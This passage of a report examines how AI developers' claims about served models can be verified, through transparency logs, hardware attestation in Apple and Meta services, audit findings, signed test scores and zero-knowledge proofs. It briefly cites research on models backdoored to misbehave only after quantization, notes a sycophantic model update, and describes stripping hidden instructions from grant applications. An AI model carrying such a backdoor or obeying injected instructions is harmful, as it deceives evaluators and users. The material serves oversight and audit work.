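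Rekor v2 is also a poor archive for statements. It records only hashes and signatures, and Sigstore tells users to keep their own copies of the signed documents. If Larkspur logged its notices there and later withdrew the one from March 5, the log would still prove that the company had signed something. An evaluator with a saved copy could hash it and prove what Larkspur had written, but if nobody had saved one, the wording would be lost. A log meant to expose withdrawn statements should hold the full text or work alongside an archive that does.

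### SCITT and its current status

The IETF's project on supply-chain transparency, known as SCITT, suits written statements better. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a "statement" can be any information about a product, including a test result or a security advisory. A release note would fit without difficulty. Registering one would work like this:

1. Larkspur signs the notice and labels it with its own name as issuer and "Lark 2" as subject.
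2. The operator checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets out what it accepts.
3. The operator adds the notice to the log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the notice is in the log.

Larkspur would publish the receipt with the notice, and readers could check both offline. The sample receipt from Birkholz and colleagues, for a log with eight entries, contains three hashes, as in the tree above. A log operator may issue a receipt only after adding the entry to the log, whereas in Certificate Transparency the operator may issue a promise to add the entry later.

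Statements about the same model would share a subject, so a reader could collect them all. A developer that learned something new about the model would add another statement instead of replacing the old one. The log's operator also has to record its registration policy in the log. If the operator began rejecting incident notices, readers could see when the policy had changed.

In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore over SCITT partly because SCITT was at an early stage and unsuitable for production. The IETF published SCITT's architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. By late November, a companion document on how programs should communicate with a log was with the IETF's editors, and a format for receipts was due for a decision on December 17, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust*.

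The same page lists 39 related drafts, many of them about AI, including proposals for recording what AI agents do, when models refuse requests, which weights a developer has released and which criteria an evaluator chose before a test. Anyone can submit a draft, so the list shows interest more than adoption. None of the titles mentions model cards, release notes or incident notices.

### Fixing a text before its release

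Some statements can't be published right away, such as an incident report about a flaw that Larkspur has not yet repaired. Suppose Larkspur logs the report's hash as a commitment on April 20 and publishes the text on May 11. Because others run and check the log, Larkspur can't backdate the report, replace it with a more favorable version or hide the commitment.

SCITT, as described by Birkholz and colleagues, lets an issuer submit a hash when a text is too large or too sensitive to send to the log. Short texts still need the added random number described earlier. Suppose Larkspur's incident reports are single lines that name one of five components, one of 365 dates and one of four levels of severity. An attacker with a laptop could hash all 7,300 possible lines in well under a second. With 32 random bytes added to the report, the attacker would have to try 2²⁵⁶ values for each line, which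 is infeasible.

A dishonest developer could still log several commitments and open only the most convenient one. Larkspur might call the flaw minor in one report and serious in another, log both hashes on April 20, and decide in May which report to reveal. The random bytes keep anyone from learning what the unopened commitment contained, but readers can still count the entries. If every commitment includes a deadline for opening it, one that stays sealed past its deadline looks suspicious.

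A log entry can reveal information even when its text is secret. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone studying a log's records could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A rival that saw Larkspur log five commitments in a week, when it usually logs one, might guess that a launch was near or that something had gone wrong. The rival would know it was a launch if the signer's address were lark3-release@larkspur.example.

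Larkspur could hide this rhythm by logging one hash every Friday, the root of a tree that holds all of that week's commitments plus some random filler. When it later published the report of April 20, it would add the few hashes that connect the report to the root. The log would then show only that the report existed by Friday, April 24. Readers also could no longer count the sealed commitments, so the dodge with two incident reports would become possible again. Larkspur would have to let an auditor see the full list, or accept that rivals will learn something from its timing.

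### One model name with several hashes

After March 10, Larkspur might serve the 8-bit version of Lark 2 in the United States while Europe still gets the 16-bit version. The two sets of files have different hashes. Even saving the same numbers in a different file format would change the hash. Hashes don't show how similar two models are, so comparing them can't reveal whether a model is a rounded copy of the original or a different company's model.

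If the log listed only the 16-bit hash, an auditor who inspected an American server would find a mismatch and might suspect a substitute. The notice therefore needs an entry for each version in use (the hashes are again invented):

```
Lark 2, version 2.3
16-bit   4be1…90d7   Europe          since March 3
8-bit    a90c…17f2   United States   since March 10
         made from 4be1…90d7
```

The last line is a claim that needs checking. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for this purpose. The record would contain both hashes, the conversion method, a hash of the conversion program and the size of the rounding errors in each layer of the model. An auditor with the original weights could then repeat the conversion and compare the results, if the program gives the same output every time. The proposal is an individual draft that expired in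 October 2026 and never had official standing.

Sharif has reason to worry about conversions. The draft cites 2025 research in which attackers prepared models that behaved well at full precision and badly after conversion, with a success rate of 88.7%. The line "made from `4be1…90d7`" would be true of such a model, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume that a safety test of the 16-bit version also covered the 8-bit one. Listing the versions separately at least lets evaluators see that there are two to test.

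### Whether a log of claims is worth having

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against expecting much from such records. It discusses blockchains, which are shared append-only records that many computers maintain together, but its argument applies equally to logs. A record offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". If a detector wrongly labels a photograph as AI-generated and someone records the label, the record preserves the mistake forever. Similarly, an entry stating that a model gave a certain answer does not prove that it did, and a hash of the weights reveals nothing about how the model behaves. The paper does identify a use for published hashes of open-weight models.

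They also expect large gaps in records of where digital content came from, because a universal registry is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that SCITT records can be incomplete too, since issuers can refuse to register their statements or register only some of them. Their remedy is for readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust.

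Ignoring statements that lack a receipt works well against forgeries but poorly when a developer tells only some people about a change. If Larkspur emails its business customers to say that the new filter blocks some chemistry questions, they won't ignore useful information just because it lacks a receipt. Larkspur could log a hash of the private email, which would at least show outsiders that a second notice exists, but it would do this only if it wanted them to know.

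A log contains only what developers submit, so it would have missed most of the model changes described earlier. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance, so it would have had nothing to submit. A log of Grok's published prompts would have preserved files that lacked the lines xAI later blamed. A log with full texts would have helped more with the system card for Claude Fable 5, because readers who want the original description of the hidden safeguard depend on copies that other people kept.

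A log can prove that a developer later contradicted its own statement. Larkspur wrote in its March 3 note that the system prompt had not changed. Suppose the company admits in a May incident report that somebody changed the prompt on March 2. Without a log, an employee could delete the claim from the March note, and readers with the original would have to argue about whose copy was genuine. With both texts in the log, anyone can show that Larkspur made two incompatible statements, and when it made them.

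I think this reply succeeds, but only under demanding conditions. The March note has to be specific, because "We made some improvements to Lark 2" is compatible with almost any later admission. Contrary evidence has to come from a source such as the company, a leak, an auditor or a test of the served model, because the log doesn't produce any. Someone also has to read both entries and notice the conflict. Larkspur might claim that a thief signed the March note, but that would be hard to believe if the company had monitored the log for two months without objecting.

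Finally, a developer that is caught has to face consequences. DigiNotar, whose business depended on trust, was bankrupt 23 days after the false Google certificate became public. An AI developer with a popular model would probably suffer little more than embarrassment over an inaccurate release note, unless a contract or law imposed a penalty.

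## Security reviews of AI services that log the software they run

Even with a public log, Larkspur could change Lark 2 without logging it. Apple and Meta have each built an AI service that makes this harder. Users' devices send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Both companies built these services to convince users that nobody at the company can read their requests, but the check also limits what the companies can change in secret.

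### How a phone checks a server

The check relies on attestation, a hardware-signed report of a machine's software. That software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what is inside. WhatsApp's service works roughly as follows, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026:

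1. When a server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip hashes the first layers of software. The result is called the measurement. These layers contain the hash of the next one and check it before loading it. Programs, models and prompts that load later need log entries of their own.
2. A user's phone connects and sends a random number.
3. The server creates a key pair. The security processor then signs a report with a secret key unique to that chip. The report covers the measurement, the new public key, the phone's random number and proofs of the log entries.
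4. The phone checks the signature using AMD's root key, which comes with the app, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
5. The phone checks that Cloudflare, which keeps the log, has signed an entry for the measurement, and that the entry is still valid.
6. If everything matches, the phone sends its request over an encrypted connection that only this server can read. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the user's data.

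The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and the public key ties the report to the machine at the other end of the connection.

Suppose Larkspur ran Lark 2 this way and had to log the hash of its weights as well as its software. When the engineer switched to 8-bit numbers on March 10, the new files would have no log entry, so customers' apps would stop connecting. To restore service, Larkspur would have to add an entry that evaluators could see. The entry might contain only a name, a date and a hash, and Larkspur still wouldn't have to write a release note. But evaluators would know that something had changed on March 10 without waiting for their own tests to detect it.

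Web browsers enforce Certificate Transparency in much the same way, but their makers are mostly independent of the certificate authorities they check. Apple and Meta, however, write the software that checks their own servers. WhatsApp's source code is not public. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review of the service, outsiders would have to do considerable work on the finished program to verify the app's behavior.

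### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, these devices encrypt each request only for servers whose software measurements match a release in an append-only log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote login through which an engineer could add software later. Without these restrictions, a server's software could change soon after startup and no longer match its measurement.

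Apple also promised to publish the software image of every release, the full set of programs a server loads, within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates are released, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can therefore see at once that the software has changed, but they may wait three months to find out how. For comparison, OpenAI introduced and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week.

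Researchers can study the images with tools that Apple released for Macs. They can check the log's consistency, download the programs in each release and run them, with minor modifications, in a virtual machine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announces source code for some components, including the one that checks attestations on a user's device. The company offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks and up to $100,000 for finding a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. Such code could change the service without a log entry.

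Apple's descriptions establish that the log covers changes to the code, but they leave unclear whether it would reveal a new model. Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code" and to publish the operating system, applications and other executable files. Model weights are data, not code, so this promise may not cover them. Apple protects its model files against tampering in the same way as its code, which should stop an intruder from altering them on a server but does not let outsiders see when Apple itself replaces one approved model with another. The research tools cannot settle the question because they run only "demonstration models". A user's device does specify a model in its request, but the same name can later refer to a new version.

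In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) notes that Apple had previously run the service only on its own servers with its own chips. The new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions. Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation uses hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chip is not enough to defeat it.

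Apple still has to approve all the software, and says it will publish all the programs for the new servers too. Google Cloud says the software that manages the machines is open source and comes from both companies. The service did not have all its protections at the start of the preview because Apple planned to phase them in over the summer. Apple also promised an updated security guide later in the year.

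The same announcement describes a large model change, a new generation of models that Apple built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. The post does not give version numbers or hashes for these models, so nothing in it connects them to the log of the surrounding software.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing service lets people use AI on their private messages, for example to summarize an unread group chat. Its log covers more kinds of model change than Apple has promised to record. Before Meta deploys a new item, it sends the item's hash to Cloudflare, which logs the hash and returns a signature.

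The log has separate sections, called namespaces, for different kinds of item. Meta's white paper lists 12, including one for the language model, one for prompts, one for the service's list of trending topics, and one for the thresholds of "integrity checks", which are probably content filters. So, in principle, new weights, an edited system prompt and an adjusted filter would each leave a public trace.

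The public can see much less of the contents. Meta has promised to release software images to eligible researchers, but it keeps models and system prompts private. An outsider can learn from the log that Meta changed a prompt, but not whether it corrected a comma or told the model to avoid a subject. Another security review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), described an arrangement in which outside companies could inspect the private items under confidentiality agreements. In its October 2026 white paper, Meta says only that these items are "maintained internally". It's unclear whether outside inspection has stopped or the paper just doesn't mention it.

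A user's phone checks the server that receives its request, known as the Orchestrator, which then checks the servers that run the models. The phone does not check the model's hash itself. This is reasonable as long as the Orchestrator's own software is in the log and checks the other servers properly. At the time of its review, Trail of Bits found that parts of this chain did not work.

### Flaws in the log and its checks

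Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group before launch to review the system. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025 and reported 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. By the final report in August, Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16 of these, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the last, which was low-risk.

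The reviewers also confirmed that much of the design worked. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing, and confirmed that the app refused to connect to servers that showed evidence of tampering. But several flaws would have let Meta, or someone inside it, serve something other than what the log appeared to show. Six concern the log directly:

| Finding | Flaw | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
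|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Outsiders could not rebuild the software images | High | Partly resolved |
| 19 | Hashes of weights and prompts left out file names | Low | Unresolved |
| 20 | Nothing checked which log an entry came from | High | Resolved |
| 21 | Proofs of log entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| 23 | A failed check did not stop the service | Low | Resolved |
| 27 | Log periods had no cryptographic link to each other | Informational | Unresolved |

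Finding 23 is the simplest. Servers were supposed to check weights and prompts against the log before starting. When the consultants altered one of these items so that it no longer matched the log, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway. Until this was fixed, the service could run a model or prompt that was not in the log, and users could not have noticed. Meta corrected the startup order, and Trail of Bits confirmed that a failed check now prevents the service from starting.

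Finding 20 affected the phones too. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitors, and the app accepted a signed entry from any of them. An insider could have recorded malicious software in a test log, where researchers would not look, and still passed the app's check. The app now accepts only a fixed set of log names. Trail of Bits still recommended that the app specify which kind of server it expects, so that a request meant for one kind cannot reach another.

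The flaw described in Finding 21 meant that approvals never expired. Even after Meta fixed a security hole, an insider could have kept using the old, vulnerable image with its genuine log entry. NCC Group found the same problem and listed it among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational, its lowest category. Meta added expiry dates, and proofs for software images now last about three weeks. It also publishes a list of revoked items every three hours.

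Meta may also be able to switch back to an earlier model without adding a new entry to the log. The published rules do not appear to require one if the earlier model's entry is still valid and Meta has not revoked it. Expiry limits this gap, but Meta's proofs for models last months because it updates them less often. The log shows which versions Meta is allowed to serve, and a reader could mistake it for a record of which version Meta is serving. API-TAIL, the outside test described earlier, was also weakest when a provider returned to the previous release, so it would not make up for this weakness in the log.

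### The finding about weights and prompts

Finding 19 matters more here than its low severity suggests, because it concerns files that determine how the model answers. Meta hashed the contents of each file in a folder, in order of file name, and then hashed the results together, but left the names out of the hash. Someone could therefore rename the files so that the software used one in place of another, such as a prompt written for a different purpose, and the folder's hash would still match the log entry.

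Trail of Bits's report is inconsistent about whether Meta fixed finding 19. The executive summary lists it as resolved, along with 20 and 21, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The detailed entry and the fix review in appendix F both list it as unresolved. The count by severity is consistent with them, because it shows only one of the four low-severity findings (5, 16, 19 and 23) as resolved, and 23 is the only one with a fix.

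Meta replied that these private files cannot run unlogged code, and that its internal reviews and access controls make the attack less feasible while it considers a longer-term solution. This reasonably addresses the privacy concern, since Meta had also replaced a model-loading system that could have let a malicious file run code. But it does not show that the served model matches its log entry, because a prompt can change a model's behavior without containing any code. Trail of Bits recommended packing each folder into a single file that preserves the names, and hashing that file.

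### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

A log entry records the hash of a software image, but people usually want to read source code. To link the source code to the image, they need a reproducible build, which always produces the same file from the same source code and tools. Anyone can then rebuild the image, hash it and compare the result with the log.

Meta's images were not reproducible. Trail of Bits was concerned that an engineer could slip an altered component into an otherwise legitimate update. Meta would then log the tampered image as usual, and all later checks would pass. Researchers could still examine the image, but a small change that has no effect in ordinary tests is hard to find in a finished program.

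Meta responded by automating its builds, tracking the origin of each component and basing the program that runs the model on vLLM, an open-source project. These measures mainly help Meta catch its own insiders, and outsiders still could not rebuild a full image. In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reported progress but said full reproducibility was still challenging. NCC Group went further, calling for open-source code and reproducible builds for everything in the system. It concluded that, until then, users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behavior into the parts they can't read.

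Reproducible builds are probably not feasible for model weights. Retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, and small differences in arithmetic could produce different weights. An auditor can confirm that a file of weights matches its logged hash, but not that Meta trained the model as it describes.

### One company to keep the history

Cloudflare divides the log into numbered periods, or epochs, and signs each one together with the time. According to Finding 27, no epoch contained the hash of the previous one. Cloudflare could therefore show one researcher an entry for an epoch and later show another researcher a different entry for the same epoch. The researchers would have to compare every epoch to discover this. If each epoch contained the previous epoch's hash, they would only need to compare the latest hash.

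Trail of Bits rated the finding informational because it had excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare from its review. Meta replied that cheating would take two separate companies, and that future versions would not require trust in any third party. The dependence on Cloudflare remained more than a year later. A footnote in the October 2026 white paper describes the log as "a simple log maintained by a third party" and says it does not use a Merkle tree.

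This is the system's main weakness in ensuring that everyone sees the same complete record. I would not expect Cloudflare to risk its reputation to hide a prompt change for Meta, but readers have to trust that it won't. A linked log with independent witnesses would largely replace that trust with a check.

### Valid reports about the wrong software

Some of the most serious findings concerned attestation. Servers loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. An insider could have used those settings to run unlogged code while the phone still received a valid report. Meta now limits what the settings can contain. Servers also did not check that the graphics chips running the models were genuine and in their protected mode, and attestation reports did not include the phone's random number. Meta fixed both problems.

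Trail of Bits concluded from the audit that developers must either include everything a server loads in the measurement or treat it as potentially hostile. It expects other companies to repeat these mistakes. That is plausible because Meta had hired experienced reviewers and designed the service around attestation from the start, yet the service still had eight high-severity flaws. Developers who added attestation to an existing chat service would have more old software to account for.

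Hardware also limits the guarantee. Researchers have extracted signing keys from earlier generations of AMD chips by physically tampering with them, and someone with such a key could forge attestation reports. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta restrict the service to newer chips and strictly control which ones it trusts. Meta now logs the identities of its approved chips, but this only partly resolved the finding, because outsiders cannot verify that nobody has tampered with a listed chip. The risk matters here because the company whose statements readers want to check also owns the servers. Still, attacking its own chips would be a complicated way for a developer to hide a change to a system prompt.

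### Private Processing in 2026

In May 2026 Meta extended Private Processing from small features to a general assistant. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Private Processing would power Incognito Chat, in which conversations are invisible to Meta and disappear by default. This brings the system closer to an ordinary chatbot, but the published reviews examined the earlier message-summary service.

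The same month, the security company Secorizon checked the log from outside. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that of the 40 namespaces Secorizon examined, 30 were still at their first epoch and 10 had not yet been set up. This seems inconsistent with Meta's description. The company releases new base images every week, so at least some namespaces should have moved well past their first epoch.

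There are several possible explanations. Secorizon examined more than three times as many namespaces as Meta's white paper lists, so some may have been old or unused. The public interface may also have failed to show existing entries. That seems more likely than a complete halt in logging, because phones should reject software images once their proofs expire. But a phone checks only that Cloudflare signed an entry, not whether researchers can find it, so the service could keep working even if the public record were useless.

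TechRepublic cautions that the result does not show that Meta could read anyone's conversations. The result does raise doubts about whether outsiders could have used the log to follow changes that spring. Other researchers can repeat the check because Cloudflare documents a public interface for retrieving epochs. A dated series of checks would be better evidence than a single one.

### A frontier developer's main chat service

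Meta and Apple have shown that attestation can work in consumer AI services. It also seems to work with very capable models. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a service that uses attestation and gives some of Google's AI features access to the company's most capable Gemini models. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) ask whether companies that offer standalone chatbots can and should adopt the same architecture.

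Private Processing has to keep Meta from seeing messages, so its servers store no conversations and the user's device sends the history again with each request. A developer that only wanted to prove which model it was serving could attest its software and weights while still storing conversations and using them to look for misuse and improve its products. This would be a weaker promise to users, but a large chat service could keep it more easily.

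Other parts would be harder. ChatGPT or Claude may use several models, search tools, filters and trial versions in a single day, across different types of chip. Every measured component would need a log entry before it went into service, even for an urgent repair at night. Engineers could no longer log in to a running server and change its software. Checking would also be difficult for people who use a chatbot in a web browser, because the provider sends them the page, including any code meant to check the provider. An independent browser extension could do the check instead, and business customers could build it into their own software.

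Under such a system, the employee who altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025 would have needed a log entry for the new prompt, or users' apps would not have connected. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta require approval from two independent teams before it logs a software image. A similar rule for prompts might have prevented the Grok change. The system would also have logged OpenAI's GPT-4o update on the day it began, even though the company considered the change too subtle to announce.

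Attestation would help less with the other cases. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sent requests to the wrong servers, but each server would have passed its check if it was running logged software. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was part of the service from its release, so the first log entry would have included the safeguard's code or settings, but a hash would not have revealed what they did. Only someone able to inspect the logged items could have found the safeguard, and Meta keeps weights and prompts private.

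The two reviews are also limited as evidence. They examined one system at one stage of development, and NCC Group warned that the code might change before launch. Neither team reviewed Cloudflare's part of the system. Both teams had source code and help from Meta's staff, so an ordinary evaluator might not be able to find the same flaws. The reviews took about 175 working days in total, mostly for a service that summarizes messages. A main chat service would take more work, and the review would have to be repeated as the software changed.

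Reviewers rated the severity of the flaws by the danger to users' privacy, so an incomplete hash of weights and prompts came near the bottom, but someone who wanted to know whether Lark 2 was still the model tested in February would rank that flaw near the top. To show that February's test score came from those weights, Larkspur would also have to run the test under attestation, because even a complete hash would not show this.

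## Experiments in proving what a model card claims

Suppose Lark 2's model card reports that the model refused 98% of the questions in a test about dangerous chemistry. Larkspur's signature shows that the company published this figure, and a log shows when. But Larkspur could have tested different weights, dropped the hardest questions or made up a higher number. A reader would want evidence that the weights with the hash `4be1…90d7` scored 98% on a specific set of questions. Anyone can rerun the test on an open-weight model. For a closed model, Larkspur could run the test on hardware that signs the result, or publish mathematical proofs that those weights produced the answers.

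### A test score signed by hardware

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, proposed hardware signatures for the claims in model cards. Their system, Laminator, runs a short scoring program inside protected hardware. The program works in three steps:

1. It hashes the model and the test data as it loads them.
2. It runs the model on every test example and calculates the score.
3. It has the processor sign both hashes and the score, along with a hash of the program itself.

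The signed result is in the format that Hugging Face's model cards use for test scores, so a reader's software can check the signature and fill in the card. The signature doesn't show whether the test data are good, so Duddu and colleagues rely on an outside organization to vouch for the data.

The Laminator experiments used six small models, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights, on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the running time of a test. This figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware, because the comparison runs also used it.

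### Signed scores for language models

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with more than 500 times as many weights as Laminator's largest model. They tested its general knowledge, its summaries and its answers to toxic requests. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions to the protected machine, both encrypted, so neither sees what the other sent. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the score goes into a public log. Each answer that customers later receive comes with a signed record linking it to the tested weights and their score. With such records, Lark 2's customers could tell whether February's result came from the model they are using.

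The prototype was slow and expensive because its protected machine had no graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar unprotected machine and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the two unprotected machines.)

Schnabl and colleagues converted the model's weights to 4 bits so that it would fit into the machine. The 4-bit version answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, while the 16-bit version, run on the graphics chip with a different context length, answered 58.9% correctly. The system can sign a record that one version came from the other, and the researchers argue that a test of the 4-bit version is then a valid approximation for the 16-bit one. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason to doubt this. Readers would be safer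 applying a score only to the version that was tested.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, removed most of the extra running time by using a protected graphics chip, NVIDIA's H100. They produced signed scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, for three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. Hashing and signing took up 0.9% to 2.5% of the total time when the questions fit into protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when the program had to read them from an ordinary disk.

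The disk is slower to use safely because the machine's owner controls it and could supply one set of questions for hashing and another for the test. The program therefore hashes each question *d* at the moment it reads it, together with the question's position in the file, and multiplies the results:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*), modulo a large prime.

A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so the program can read the questions in random order and still get the expected hash. If the owner replaces a question or swaps two of them, the hash changes.

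These percentages again leave out the cost of the protected hardware itself. The design assumes that a model's weights fit into one graphics chip's memory. It does not cover physical attacks, which are also a weak point of Meta's service.

Another difficulty is that outside evaluators who test a closed model through its owner's service have to reveal their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to protect both the evaluator and the model's owner. In August 2026, a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined reported a live test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As far as the team knew, no outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret.

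A signed score can also cover only part of the service customers use. The record that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for a test covers the model, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the questions and the score, but not the safety filters of a live service. Those filters can matter more than anything in the record, as Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 showed. Larkspur would need to include its filters and system prompt in the test and add their hashes to the record.

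### Proving a sum without showing the numbers

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody ran a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the weights. Larkspur would publish a commitment to Lark 2's weights and then prove that those weights produce a given answer from a given prompt. The checker would not have to trust Larkspur's machines or a chip maker.

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck, which verifies such a sum without adding it up. Suppose Larkspur has committed to four hidden numbers, 1, 3, 4 and 7, and claims that they add up to 15. Larkspur writes them as the values of one formula, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, at the four points where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

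1. Larkspur adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 5*x*. The checker sets *x* to 0 and then to 1, gets 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 7. The expression 5 + 5*x* then equals 40, so *f*(7, 0) and *f*(7, 1) must add up to 40.
3. Larkspur sends *f*(7, *y*) = 15 + 10*y*. The checker sets *y* to 0 and 1, gets 15 and 25, and confirms the total of 40.
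4. The checker picks a random *y*, say 4, which gives 55. Larkspur uses its commitment to prove that *f*(7, 4) really is 55.

If Larkspur claimed a total of 16, it would have to send a false expression in step 1. The graphs of the true and false expressions are different lines, so they cross at most once. Unless the checker happens to pick the *x* where they cross, Larkspur would have to defend another false total in the next step, and it would almost certainly fail the check against the commitment. A sum of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds.

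In practice, programs compute the "random" picks by hashing the messages so far, so anyone can check a finished proof without talking to Larkspur. For operations that are not sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The exchange above would also reveal something about the hidden numbers, so zero-knowledge systems add random masks.

### What proofs cost in late 2026

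Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes much more because the developer has to account for every intermediate number in the model's calculations. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues.

Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company wants users to be able to detect a reseller that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with the answers. The same proof would also expose a substitution by the developer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system and compares the two.

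FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token, and that it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as answering.

This is far too much for every answer a popular chatbot gives, but it may be acceptable for a test the developer runs once. At 111 tokens per second, proving the answers to 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one chip. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of an answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. Solberg gives 1,024 tokens as its measured length, so proving a test in which the model spends hours on a programming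 task is not yet feasible.

Sable proves whole answers, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Sable is meant for open-weight models because it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the small differences between runs that ordinary arithmetic causes. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But the proof applies only to the whole-number version, so Larkspur would have to serve that version or list it separately in its notices. *FlashProve-Next*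 (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from an ordinary service without changing it, but needed 450 seconds of computing on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

A developer can save work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, as in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). The method has scaled to a 70-billion-weight model, though only in a single run. Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If the checker picked 8 of 80 layers at random, it would miss a single altered layer nine times out of ten.

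FlashProve and Sable prove which answers a model gave, but not its score. Readers can mark those answers themselves if the questions are public, but if the questions are secret, the proof has to cover the marking too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to this by proving that committed weights reach a stated score on texts an auditor has chosen. The score measures how well the model predicts the texts. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, proving the operations that the method covers took 131 seconds.

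| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reported extra cost | Up to 11% of running time, plus the cost of the protected hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 70 to 95 times the work of answering (Pogorelec) |
| Largest model | 8 billion weights, for a full test score | 400.7 billion weights, for single answers |
| What readers must trust | The chip makers, the measured software and whoever has physical access to the machine | The cryptography and the programs that make and check proofs |
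| Main catch | The developer may own the machine | The proof covers a whole-number version of the model |

For most test scores, protected hardware is the more practical choice today. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using when readers suspect that the developer would tamper with its own machines, but they still require some trust in software. Anthropic has computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's mathematical design, though Solberg notes that the programs that implement it have only been tested.

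### One record for the model, the prompt and the output

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out in detail what a signed record should contain. In this design, which has no prototype yet, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications, and a human panel makes the final decisions. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. Applicants still need to know that it used the rules it had adopted. The procedure is as follows:

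1. Before the competition, the agency logs a signed list with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software.
2. When an application arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
3. Protected hardware combines the prompt, the rules and the cleaned text, hashes the whole input and runs the model.
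4. The hardware signs one record that contains all these hashes, the scores and the time.

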